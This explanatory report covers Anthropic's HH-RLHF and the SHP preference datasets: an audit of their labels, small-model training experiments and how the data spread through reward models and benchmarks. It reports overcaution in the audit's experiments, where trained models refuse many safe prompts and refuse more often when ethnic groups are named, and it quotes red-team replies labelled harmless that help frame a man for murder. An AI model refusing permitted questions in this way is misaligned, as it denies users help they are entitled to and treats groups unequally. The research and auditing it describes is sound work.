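Anthropic published the helpfulness data with its paper and promised to release the harmlessness data later. Both are now available as one dataset. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues at McGill University and the Mila institute in Quebec counted 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs in their 2024 audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Of the training pairs, 118,263 are about helpfulness, leaving 42,537 for harmlessness.

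### Leaving harm undefined

Anthropic gave red-teamers suggestions for attacks but did not define harm. Bai and colleagues say this was partly because they hoped a larger, varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for money as a smaller dataset with more intensive checks.

They also had a narrower aim than many later users of the dataset. They were testing training techniques, and the workers' common sense was enough for that. They say that they avoided the question of how deployed models should behave, and that researchers alone should not answer it. As one possible approach, they suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a high-quality preference dataset, under a governance structure that gives more of society a say. They write that such datasets "could even begin to establish standards for behavior",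 but they did not present HH-RLHF as one.

The researchers released the data "for others to use in their research". They did so because they had benefited from other people's public data, and because they thought outsiders could not check claims about safety if each company kept its data to itself. They acknowledged that language models can be used for harm, but did not see this as a reason to withhold preference data.

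The paper also mentions several things that the data is not good for:

- **Honesty.** The researchers did not expect human feedback to be the best way to train it, because people can't penalise errors that they don't notice.
- **Programming.** The workers probably had little coding expertise and Anthropic never asked them to test it, so there are few conversations about code.
- **Teaching good responses to harmful requests.** The researchers describe the red-team data as "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". They recommend that others who want to train harmless models ask workers to choose the better reply instead.

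### Two halves that pull in opposite directions

The last of these warnings came from experience. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues think the data made this likely. To score well on a red-team prompt, a model probably only has to recognise the request as harmful and refuse with something like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than being helpful. A better reply would explain what is wrong with the request, and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. The researchers call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". But because workers steered conversations towards the worse reply, the data contains few sophisticated responses to harmful requests, especially after the first turn, so a model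 can't learn from it what to do instead of giving a harmful answer. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

The helpfulness and harmlessness halves conflict so strongly that reward models trained on only one did significantly worse than chance on the other. The researchers found this by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons at a time and varying the mix in steps of 10%, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would score 50% on it, so a model that scores lower must have learned features that predict the wrong answer. This is probably because a reply that complies with the request tends to win in one half of the dataset and lose in the other.

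Reward models trained on a mixture of the two halves did well on both, and the largest models were the least sensitive to the proportions. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the conversation and then apply the matching standard. If so, a model that identifies harmful conversations by the wrong features will treat some innocent questions as attacks.

### Reading the "harmless" answers

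Chehbouni and colleagues examined the dataset's contents and surveyed 100 papers that cite Anthropic's work. They believe theirs is the first external audit of a preference dataset.

The two halves have almost no subject matter in common. The helpfulness conversations cover topics such as cooking, history and holidays, and typically use words like "oregano". The harmlessness conversations include piracy, relationships and alcohol, and their typical words are slurs and terms related to crime. When the auditors ran a topic model on each half, the only shared topic was the conversation between human and assistant itself.

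They also counted uses of 50 terms for groups of people, taken from earlier research on bias. "Old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness prompts, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmlessness prompts. A model could pick up these differences as misleading clues.

The auditors grouped the red-team prompts by similarity and found ten clusters. Four are about violence, drugs, theft and other crimes, two are about racist or otherwise offensive speech, and three are about sex, invasions of privacy and cruel pranks. The auditors call the last cluster "irrelevant", and it includes a question about whether time flows only forward. Elsewhere in the data, a worker asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for the type or severity of harm, so such prompts count as much in training as prompts about violent crime.

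Chehbouni and colleagues call this mixture a "safety bundle" and argue that privacy leaks, social bias and instructions for crime need different remedies. Judging by their own clusters, a developer could roughly separate some of these problems after the data is collected.

The main part of the audit concerns the answers. The auditors read 400 harmlessness conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the total, into them. They classified only the answer labelled as harmless, by what it did, regardless of whether it was better than the alternative.

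| Category | What the "harmless" answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

In one acceptable answer, the assistant calls a user's rant about old people a little unfair and asks what has upset them. In an unhelpful one, a user requests a list of perverse words, and the whole reply is a placeholder in angle brackets. The auditors illustrate the harmful category with a pair of replies to a user who claims to be a detective and wants to frame a homeless man for murder. In the rejected reply, the assistant suggests accusing the man of a second killing. In the "harmless" reply, it asks whether the detective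 has any homeless friends to choose from.

Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because the label seems to identify a good answer but only identifies the less bad of two. The instructions to red-teamers strengthen this point. The worker in this case picked the second killing as the more harmful reply and never had to say whether the other one was acceptable.

If workers always spotted the more harmful reply, the "harmless" reply would itself be harmful only if both were. If 66% of all replies to red-teamers were harmful, and the two replies in a pair were independent, both would be harmful in 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44% of pairs, which matches the audit. But the two replies answer the same message and often come from the same model, so they will tend to be harmful together, and a lower rate of harmful replies would be enough to produce the same result. A weak model under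 attack from people who keep choosing its worst replies could well produce this many bad pairs.

The unhelpful answers have a similar origin. A model that fails to understand a request for stolen goods does less harm than one that answers it, so its reply is labelled as the preferred one. The label is the same whether the reply is safe because the model recognised a problem or because it was confused.

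How much this matters depends on how developers use the data. A reward model learns only from the difference between the two replies, and framing a man for one murder is less harmful than framing him for two. Supervised fine-tuning, however, trains a model to imitate the chosen answers, including the harmful ones. If the audit's sample is representative, the training data contains about 18,600 harmful answers among those chosen for harmlessness, or nearly 12% of all chosen answers. Developers who first fine-tune on the chosen answers and then run DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues suggested for public datasets, train their models on all of these harmful answers.

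The categories involve judgement, and only one auditor sorted each conversation. To check their work, the auditors sorted another 400 conversations, with two readers for each. The two readings agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the sizes of the categories, this means the readers gave the same verdict on roughly 70% of conversations. They disagreed, for example, about a reply expressing a wish that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one found harmful and the other acceptable.

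The overall shares barely changed between the two readings, although the counts given for one of them add up to 413 instead of 400. So the broad finding that only a small minority of "harmless" answers are good refusals looks fairly reliable, even though the judgment of any single answer is not.

Other datasets have this problem too. BeaverTails, a later safety dataset that builds on Anthropic's red-team material, has a separate safety label for each answer as well as a ranking. By those labels, 45% of the preferred answers are harmful, about the same share as in the audit. But developers can use the labels to find and remove these answers.

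### What small models learned from it

To find out how HH-RLHF affects a model, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on it. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any safety behaviour would have to come from HH-RLHF. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then DPO, using the same settings as Rafailov and colleagues.

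The experiment compared three versions of the data. The first contained only the helpfulness pairs, and the second was the full dataset. For the third, the auditors removed the 6,724 pairs (about 4% of the total) whose prompts mentioned one of the 50 group terms, to see whether these terms had become a warning sign.

The test set, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look risky. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and a program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

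| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| | Without group terms | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| | Without group terms | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |
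| | Without group terms | 59.3% | 21.4% |

The harmlessness data clearly had an effect. Models trained on helpfulness alone refused almost nothing, while those trained on the full dataset refused about half of the unsafe prompts and a much smaller share of the safe ones. They also produced less toxic language in a separate test. The auditors gave GPT-2 large a set of toxic prompts, each 25 times. It produced at least one toxic continuation for 54% of the prompts after training on helpfulness alone, and for 16% after training on the full dataset. The other two models improved less.

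However, the models also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts, and many of these refusals were apologies for not understanding. When the auditors asked Pythia how to terminate a contract, the version trained on helpfulness gave an answer, while the version trained on the full dataset apologised for not understanding the question. It gave much the same reply to a question about replicating the effects of the atomic bombs. The word "sorry" appears in 20% of the replies from GPT-2 large after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. One would expect this from models that had learned to imitate the 44.5% of "harmless" answers that simply fail.

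The most worrying result is that refusal rates for safe prompts varied with the group of people named. The auditors inserted each of the 50 terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination, so that versions of each prompt differed only in the group they named. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older".

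Models trained on the third version of the data, which left out the pairs that mentioned group terms, refused safe prompts less often for almost every term. This helps explain the gaps, because it suggests that the models had learned from the dataset to associate such terms with harm. But GPT-2 large also refused 12 points fewer of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so part of the change may be a general drop in refusals, and Pythia did not improve on the safe prompts in XSTest as a whole.

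There are other reasons not to read too much into the exact percentages. These models are tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models are better at handling the two halves of the data together, so a large model might make fewer crude associations. Phrase matching misses refusals worded differently and, as the Pythia example shows, counts confused replies as cautious ones. The auditors also did not train the same models on a different safety dataset, so they can't tell whether another one would have caused fewer false refusals. The experiment does show that failures visible in the data can reappear in a model trained on it in a standard way.

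### A language model's verdict on the whole dataset

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), a second study from that year, seems to contradict the audit. It used GPT-4 Turbo to label both answers in all 160,800 training pairs for 19 features. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 94.2% of the chosen answers and 89.5% of the rejected ones as harmless. The audit implies that only 56% of the chosen answers in the harmlessness half are harmless, even if we count the unhelpful answers along with the acceptable ones.

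The gap is partly due to what the two studies counted. The *SEAL* figure covers the whole dataset, and nearly three quarters of that is ordinary requests for help. But this can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 Turbo rated 5.8% of the chosen answers as harmful, or about 9,300. Even if all of them were in the harmlessness part of the dataset, they would make up only 22% of it, and the remaining 78% would be harmless, which is still far above 56%.

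The rest of the gap probably comes from different definitions of harm. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the last reply was harmless "to the human", meaning the user. A reply that helps the user frame someone else is arguably harmless to the user. The auditors counted any explicit answer to a red-team request as harmful. That rule may count too many replies as harmful, since some of the requests were as innocent as the one about alphabet soup.

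Revel and colleagues stress that their labels are not a ground truth. They repeated the labeling on 1% of the data with two smaller open models, which largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness. This agreement makes it less likely that the labels reflect a quirk of one model, but the wording of the question could still have affected them. The audit's categories are more useful for judging whether the "harmless" answers are good examples to imitate, because people read the answers for that purpose.

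For 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers read some pairs themselves and also found that the answers were often indistinguishable.

The two studies are compatible on refusals. GPT-4 Turbo classed 4.8% of the chosen answers and 4.8% of the rejected answers as refusals. If all the chosen refusals were in the harmlessness subset, they would make up 18% of its chosen answers, so refusals are a small minority there by either method. In the dataset as a whole, a refusal is about as likely to be rejected as chosen, and a model has to use the prompt to predict which.

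## How did these datasets reach so many models?

In their 2024 audit, Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on HH-RLHF and over 1,000 citations of it. They found the models by searching Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, for model pages that list HH-RLHF as training data.

This method misses many cases. Developers don't have to list their data, and some use copies with other names. In May 2024, Hugging Face hosted a processed copy of HH-RLHF with about 5,800 downloads, as well as a Korean version of SHP. Either dataset can also influence a model that never trained on it, if its developers used a reward model that did. On the other hand, the count gives an obscure experiment the same weight as a popular assistant.

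HH-RLHF and SHP spread in four main ways. Developers trained language models on them directly, mixed them with other preference data, reused reward models trained on them, and evaluated models with tests that favour similar preferences. The developers' papers document most of these steps, but a few are inferences.

### Training on HH-RLHF alone

Researchers who invent a training method need data to test it on, and HH-RLHF lets them compare their results with earlier ones. *MallowsPO* (2024), for example, presents a variant of DPO. To compare it with ordinary DPO, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with a β of 0.1, following the original DPO paper.

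*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a less direct use. The researchers fine-tuned Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, a small open model, on the preferred answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, then had it write new answers to the dataset's prompts. They used scores from the reward model UltraRM as the "ground truth" for what people prefer. UltraRM's training data included the same part of HH-RLHF, so the crowdworkers' preferences entered the experiment twice, as examples to imitate and through the scores.

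Both cases involve models of about three billion parameters, built to compare methods. They are good evidence that HH-RLHF became a standard research dataset, but not that it shaped the assistants most people used.

### Mixing the datasets with others

Reward models usually need more variety than one dataset offers. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) trained reward models on HH-RLHF alone, and then on HH-RLHF combined with both comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project and a set of answers with preferences from GPT-4.

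UltraRM is a larger example. Cui and colleagues trained it on 749,702 pairs from four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 45% |
| SHP | 198,556 | 26% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness only | 118,263 | 16% |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | 92,858 | 12% |

UltraFeedback is known for its AI feedback, but more than half of the pairs used to train the reward model released with it have labels from people or from votes. The training data included SHP because of its strict filtering, and HH-RLHF to add conversations with several turns.

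The evidence linking these datasets to Meta's Llama 2, a much more widely used family of models, is second-hand. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes training on a mixture of open datasets, following the example of Llama 2 and PairRM, a small reward model. This suggests that Meta used public preference data, but doesn't establish which datasets or how much of each.

### The RLHFlow mixture in numbers

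Dong and colleagues belong to RLHFlow, a project by researchers at Salesforce, the University of Illinois and elsewhere that publishes data, code and models for preference training. Its data mixtures are unusually easy to trace because it published the number of pairs from each source. Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) described the early versions in a March blog post, and the *RLHF Workflow* paper followed in May with a mixture of ten datasets. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) used a version with eight, which leaves out two smaller sets on code and mathematics.

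| Version | All pairs | HH-RLHF | SHP | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, March 2024 | 256,429 | 115,547 | 55,916 | 67% |
| Version 2, March 2024 | 528,032 | 115,547 | 109,526 | 43% |
| Ten datasets, May 2024 | 848,965 | 115,396 | 93,301 | 25% |
| Eight datasets, 2025 paper | 796,391 | 115,396 | 93,301 | 26% |

The two datasets' combined share fell from two thirds to a quarter within a few months, although the amount of HH-RLHF data hardly changed. Much of the fall is due to UltraFeedback, whose contribution grew from 62,793 pairs in the first version to 340,025 in the ten-dataset mixture. The group at first took one pair per prompt, but later took every pair of answers with different scores, up to six per prompt, which Xiong and colleagues found worked better in practice.

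HH-RLHF and SHP supply a quarter of the pairs in the ten-dataset mixture but 44% of the prompts. They also supply about three quarters of the human-labelled pairs, because GPT models labelled six of the ten datasets. A developer who used this mixture in 2024 was already training mostly on AI feedback, and most of the human feedback came from Anthropic's crowdworkers and Reddit voters.

RLHFlow filtered both datasets. Dong and colleagues dropped SHP pairs in which one comment only narrowly outscored the other and limited the number of pairs per post, much as SHP's makers had done for SteamSHP-XL. This left just under a quarter of the dataset. They took only the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and removed those with two identical answers. The mixture therefore excludes the red-team pairs, in which many of the "harmless" answers are harmful.

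The early versions had no safety data, and reward models trained on them did badly on safety. Xiong and colleagues tested reward models based on Google's Gemma 2B by having them pick the better of two answers. On safety questions, the model trained on the first version was right 39% of the time and the one trained on the second version 45%, where guessing would give 50%. After they added 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset, the score rose to 80%. Bai and colleagues had found the same conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. In this line of models, HH-RLHF therefore supplied a standard for helpfulness, while the standard for safety came largely from other sources.

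### From the mixture to FsfairX

Dong and colleagues used the ten datasets to train a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The project released its model of this kind, FsfairX, by April 2024.

The evidence strongly suggests that FsfairX was trained on these ten datasets, but its developers don't confirm it. Their Hugging Face page, *FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1* (2024), gives the base model and the training script but doesn't list the training data. They say the licence derives from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which is one of the ten datasets. The stronger evidence is from RewardBench, a test for reward models. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists FsfairX's scores in the four main categories as 99.4, 65.1, 87.8 and 86.4, and Dong and colleagues report the same four scores for the reward model they trained on the ten datasets.

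It is not entirely certain which mixture RLHFlow used for the released model. The model's page lists slightly higher scores in two categories, perhaps because the test changed. RLHFlow also recommended another mixture, with "700K" in its name, and could have used that one instead.

If the inference is right, a quarter of the pairs used to train FsfairX come from HH-RLHF and SHP. Their influence on its preferences may be larger or smaller than that, because some pairs change a reward model more than others. Dong and colleagues' results don't show what either dataset added, because both mixtures they tested include the two datasets.

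FsfairX had 12,240 downloads in the month before July 2024. By May 2026, its monthly downloads on Hugging Face had fallen to about 2,100. Other reward models came from RLHFlow's earlier mixtures. The group trained *RM-Mistral-7B* on a mixture that combines the second version with safety data, and made the mixture available for download. Another developer trained *Llama 3 8b rm mixture*, which had 6,625 monthly downloads in February 2025, on a dataset with the same name. Between 33% and 40% of the mixture's pairs come from HH-RLHF and SHP, depending on how much safety data it contains.

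### Models that learned from the reward model's choices

A reward model can pass on the preferences in its training data to models whose developers never open that data. Dong and colleagues used their own reward model this way because they considered new human feedback too expensive for open projects. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 base model on example answers, then trained it in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model ranked the answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a new preference pair for DPO.

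The prompts came from six public sources, which did not include HH-RLHF or SHP, and the model wrote the answers itself. The prompts and answers used for fine-tuning therefore included nothing from Anthropic's crowdworkers or Reddit, but the reward model that chose every winning answer had learned partly from both. The three rounds of training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2% to 31.3%. This test measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length.

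RLHFlow's next reward model, ArmoRM, builds on the Llama 3 reward model by Dong and colleagues. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wanted a reward model whose scores people could understand. They kept the earlier model's parameters fixed and added a layer that rates each answer on 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. Another small network, the gating layer, sets how much each quality counts based on the prompt. For example, safety should count for more in a request that could lead to a dangerous answer than in a maths problem.

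HH-RLHF and SHP helped train both the parameters that ArmoRM inherited and its gating layer, which helps determine which qualities matter for a given prompt. Wang and colleagues trained the gating layer on about a million pairs, including 157,000 from HH-RLHF and 93,000 from SHP, so the two again make up about a quarter. Because the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF has only 118,263 training pairs, the 157,000 must include pairs from the red-team half, which RLHFlow's earlier mixtures left out.

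*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method for producing training data without human writers, then used both reward models. The researchers gave Llama 3 only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model generated a user's request and then answered it. The researchers collected four million requests this way and used FsfairX to rate the quality of the answers. Developers can use these ratings to filter the data.

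To make preference pairs, Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 write five answers to each selected request. ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones. This produced two datasets of 100,000 examples. On AlpacaEval 2, models fine-tuned on requests and answers from the larger Llama 3 reached at most 25%, and DPO on the ArmoRM-ranked pairs raised the score to 50%. Llama 3 generated all the text, so ArmoRM contributed only the choice between answers.

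Researchers have also used FsfairX to check other preference datasets. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used it to score the pairs in five datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. In four of the five, FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the pairs that did well on several measures, including agreement with FsfairX. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks.

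The FsfairX score probably isn't independent for at least UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, since both are in the ten-dataset mixture used to train FsfairX, though Djuhera and colleagues describe the score as an independent signal. They got similar results in a smaller test with a second reward model, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to FsfairX. Still, a pair was more likely to enter UltraMix if its label agreed with a reward model trained partly on Reddit votes.

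Each step in these chains has its own evidence:

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF and SHP to the ten-dataset mixture | Documented | Published pair counts |
| Ten-dataset mixture to the RLHFlow Llama 3 reward model | Documented | The *RLHF Workflow* paper |
| Ten-dataset mixture to the released FsfairX | Inferred | Same base model and matching test scores |
| RLHFlow Llama 3 reward model to ArmoRM | Documented | ArmoRM paper |
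| HH-RLHF and SHP to ArmoRM's gating layer | Documented | Published pair counts |
| FsfairX and ArmoRM to Magpie data | Documented | *Magpie* paper |
| FsfairX to UltraMix | Documented | UltraMix paper |

The reuse went beyond chatbots. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) describes a system that removes private information from text and uses ArmoRM to choose between possible rewrites. The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms lists eleven research projects that had used RLHFlow's models or code, and later ones include *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Each step makes it harder to tell how much of the original signal is left. The documents show where the preferences could have spread, but measuring how much of their influence remained would take experiments that remove HH-RLHF and SHP at the start of the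 chain.

### Tests that favour familiar preferences

Benchmark scores affect which data spreads because developers use them to choose reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public leaderboard that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers in categories such as chat, safety and reasoning. In April 2024, FsfairX was the best open model on the leaderboard, as its developers noted on the model's page. Xu and colleagues cited the RewardBench paper as their reason for choosing FsfairX as the reward model for Magpie.

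The benchmark has four main categories and a fifth, "prior sets", which counts half as much as each of the others and so makes up one ninth of the overall score. Wang and colleagues' results for several models show an odd pattern in the prior sets. The second column of this table is the average of the four main categories.

| Reward model | Main categories | Prior sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
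| HelpSteer2 model, 340 billion parameters | 92.0 | 67.4 | 89.3 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 90.8 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| HelpSteer2 model, 70 billion | 88.8 | 66.5 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 85.9 | 70.9 | 84.2 |
| RLHFlow's first Llama 3 reward model, 8 billion | 84.7 | 74.9 | 83.6 |

The RLHFlow reward model has the lowest average on the main categories and the highest score on the prior sets. ArmoRM is 1.2 points behind the 340-billion-parameter model on the main categories, but the prior sets reduce the gap to 0.3 points in the overall score.

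The prior sets are older test data. They probably resemble the older public datasets in RLHFlow's mixture, which would give models trained on HH-RLHF and SHP an advantage. This is an inference from the scores, and the evidence is modest because GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 72.6 on the prior sets, only about two points below ArmoRM. The benchmark also gives these sets little weight, so any advantage would mostly affect close rankings.

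Training and evaluation overlap more fully in *MallowsPO*, which trained models on HH-RLHF, then tested them on prompts from HH-RLHF, SHP and another dataset, with ArmoRM as the judge. It treated SHP as unfamiliar data, which was true for the trained models but not for ArmoRM. The comparison between the two training methods may still be fair because ArmoRM scored both. But "better" here means closer to preferences that ArmoRM had partly learned from the test datasets.

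### What the citing papers used HH-RLHF for

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the papers that cite Bai and colleagues' work to see how researchers used HH-RLHF. They picked the papers by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which depends partly on citations, date and publication venue, so the sample leans towards prominent work.

Fewer than half of the papers were about safety. Most either used HH-RLHF as a benchmark for methods that optimise for human preferences or cited the original paper as background. This fits the laboratory use described above. When researchers compare training methods, the quality of the chosen answer to a question about robbery hardly matters, provided that every method trains on the same labels. Bad labels become a problem when someone uses the resulting model, or a reward model trained on the same data, as if the labels were a reliable guide to what a safe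 answer looks like.

Half of the papers mention the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", as a drawback of making models safer. Bai and colleagues had presented the trade-off as a limitation of their data. The auditors argue that later researchers lost sight of this and came to see the conflict as inevitable whatever the data. They accept that some conflicts are real, since a fully helpful model would explain how to kill someone and a harmless one would not. But refusing an innocent question because it mentions an ethnic group makes nobody safer, so it makes little sense to call the refusal a drawback of safety.

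The auditors' argument is persuasive because the conflict shrank in Bai and colleagues' own experiments when they used mixed training data and larger reward models. So part of the trade-off comes from the data and model size. But the survey can't show that HH-RLHF caused the wider belief, because researchers might have reached the same view from using chatbots that refuse too much.

The terms "helpful" and "harmless" also spread further than the data. Chehbouni and colleagues note that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2 were trained to be both. A company can adopt these aims and collect its own labels, so this is not evidence that either model was trained on HH-RLHF.

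### Why developers chose them

HH-RLHF was early and large for its time. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, it was the first open dataset to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. An early GitHub list of public preference data, *awesome llm human preference datasets*, includes 170,000 comparisons for HH-RLHF, 64,000 examples for OpenAI's summaries and 20,000 comparisons for WebGPT. The latter two also covered narrower tasks, while HH-RLHF contains open-ended conversations of the kind people have with an assistant. SHP later offered more than twice as many pairs as HH-RLHF, all written by people.

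The datasets' legal terms were permissive enough in practice. Wang and colleagues state that all the datasets they used, including HH-RLHF and SHP, are available for research, but only some for commercial purposes. SHP's licence leaves questions about Reddit users' rights unresolved, but these evidently did not stop researchers from including the dataset in mixtures and releasing the results.

Convenience probably mattered as much as quality. RLHFlow converted many preference datasets to a single format, so developers could combine them without writing new code for each. Torchtune, a library for training models with the PyTorch software, includes a function that loads RLHFlow's copy of the helpfulness data by default, according to PyTorch's *hh_rlhf_helpful_dataset* documentation. Xiong and colleagues report that training RM-Mistral-7B took about 11 hours on eight graphics processors, so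 someone with that hardware could have a competitive reward model by the next day. Collecting new human labels would have taken far more time and money.

Once a few influential papers had used the datasets, later researchers had another reason to use them. A new method tested on different data would be hard to compare with DPO, and a reward model trained on a different mixture would be hard to compare with UltraRM or FsfairX. The datasets' usefulness for comparison doesn't depend on the quality of their labels, and it grows with every paper that uses them.

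Developers could avoid the defaults if they were willing to do more work. *Xwin-LM* (2024) used 239,904 new preference pairs, built from real users' queries, instead of existing datasets such as HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Its stated aim was to study the whole training process, not to build the strongest possible reward model.

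## How reliable are the labels?

Each pair in HH-RLHF has one label, from the worker who was chatting with the model. If a label looks wrong, the dataset doesn't show why. The worker may have misread a reply, wanted something most people don't want, or had no preference and clicked on one reply to keep the conversation going. These causes affect training differently, and a fix for one can make another worse, though researchers often call them all "noise".

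A mistake is a label that the worker would take back after a second look. For example, Anthropic told workers never to reward an exact air fare, so a worker who rewarded one because it looked useful made a mistake. Random mistakes weaken what a reward model learns, but if the mistakes follow a pattern, the model learns the pattern.

Two careful people can choose differently without either label being wrong, for example because one likes short answers and the other likes detail. A reward model trained on both labels learns an average that may suit neither person.

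Sometimes a person has no settled preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. A worker choosing between these might well choose differently a week later. If people pick at random in such cases, their picks have the same effect as random mistakes, and someone who guesses on half of the pairs will give the "wrong" label on a quarter of all pairs. But if the guesses depend on wording or on which reply comes first, the model may learn that bias.

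To tell these cases apart, researchers need several people to label the same pair, and the same person to label it more than once.

### The arithmetic of error

Suppose that a share $p$ of careful labels would favour answer A, and that random error reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels. The share that favours A in the dataset is then

$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

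If $p$ is 90% and error reverses a quarter of the labels, A wins 67.5% of the time through correct labels and 2.5% through reversed ones, or 70% in total. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the answers shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85. The difference is still positive, so a reward model trained on enough of these labels will rank A first.

| True preference for A | Preference in the data | True reward gap | Reward gap in the data |
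|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |

Label errors shrink the strongest preferences the most. At this error rate, no answer can win more than 75% of the time, so the gap can't exceed 1.10. A choice that nearly everyone would make, such as refusing to give out a stranger's home address, looks only slightly clearer than one that one person in ten would dispute. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward is weighed against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers can lower the penalty to compensate, but that doesn't restore the proportions between strong and weak preferences.

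More data helps against random error. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random halves the margin by which the preferred answer's share of labels exceeds 50%, so it takes about four times as many labels to detect that margin with the same confidence.

Systematic error is worse than random error. Suppose 90% of people would prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident false answer if they checked the facts, but workers rarely check, which reverses 60% of the labels on such pairs. The honest answer then wins only 42% of the time, and its reward is 0.32 lower than the false answer's. Collecting another ten thousand labels the same way would only make the 42% estimate more precise. The workers' preference for dead links probably arose this way, and herding among Reddit voters could have a similar effect in SHP.

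This problem can be easy to miss in an overall error rate. If such pairs make up 5% of a dataset, reversing 60% of their labels raises that rate by only three percentage points.

### How often people agree

The most direct evidence about HH-RLHF's labels comes from its makers, Bai and colleagues, who compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on a small sample of about 320 test-set pairs. The two groups agreed on about 63% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers called this poor compared with similar projects. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT, for instance, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

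The error rate implied by the 63% agreement depends on why researchers and workers disagree. If every pair has a correct answer, and the two groups make independent errors equally often, each is wrong on about 24% of pairs. If the researchers are always right, the workers are wrong on 37%. If nobody makes mistakes, the whole 37% is real disagreement. The "quarter of labels" in the arithmetic above is therefore a plausible figure for HH-RLHF, but not a measured one.

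The sample is also small enough that chance could move the result by about five points either way. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard, because their reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set. But Anthropic had already dropped the pairs on which workers expressed the weakest preference, and agreement on those would probably have been even lower.

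The largest reward model was trained on the workers' labels, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This suggests that some of the workers' errors were random and partly cancelled out over many examples.

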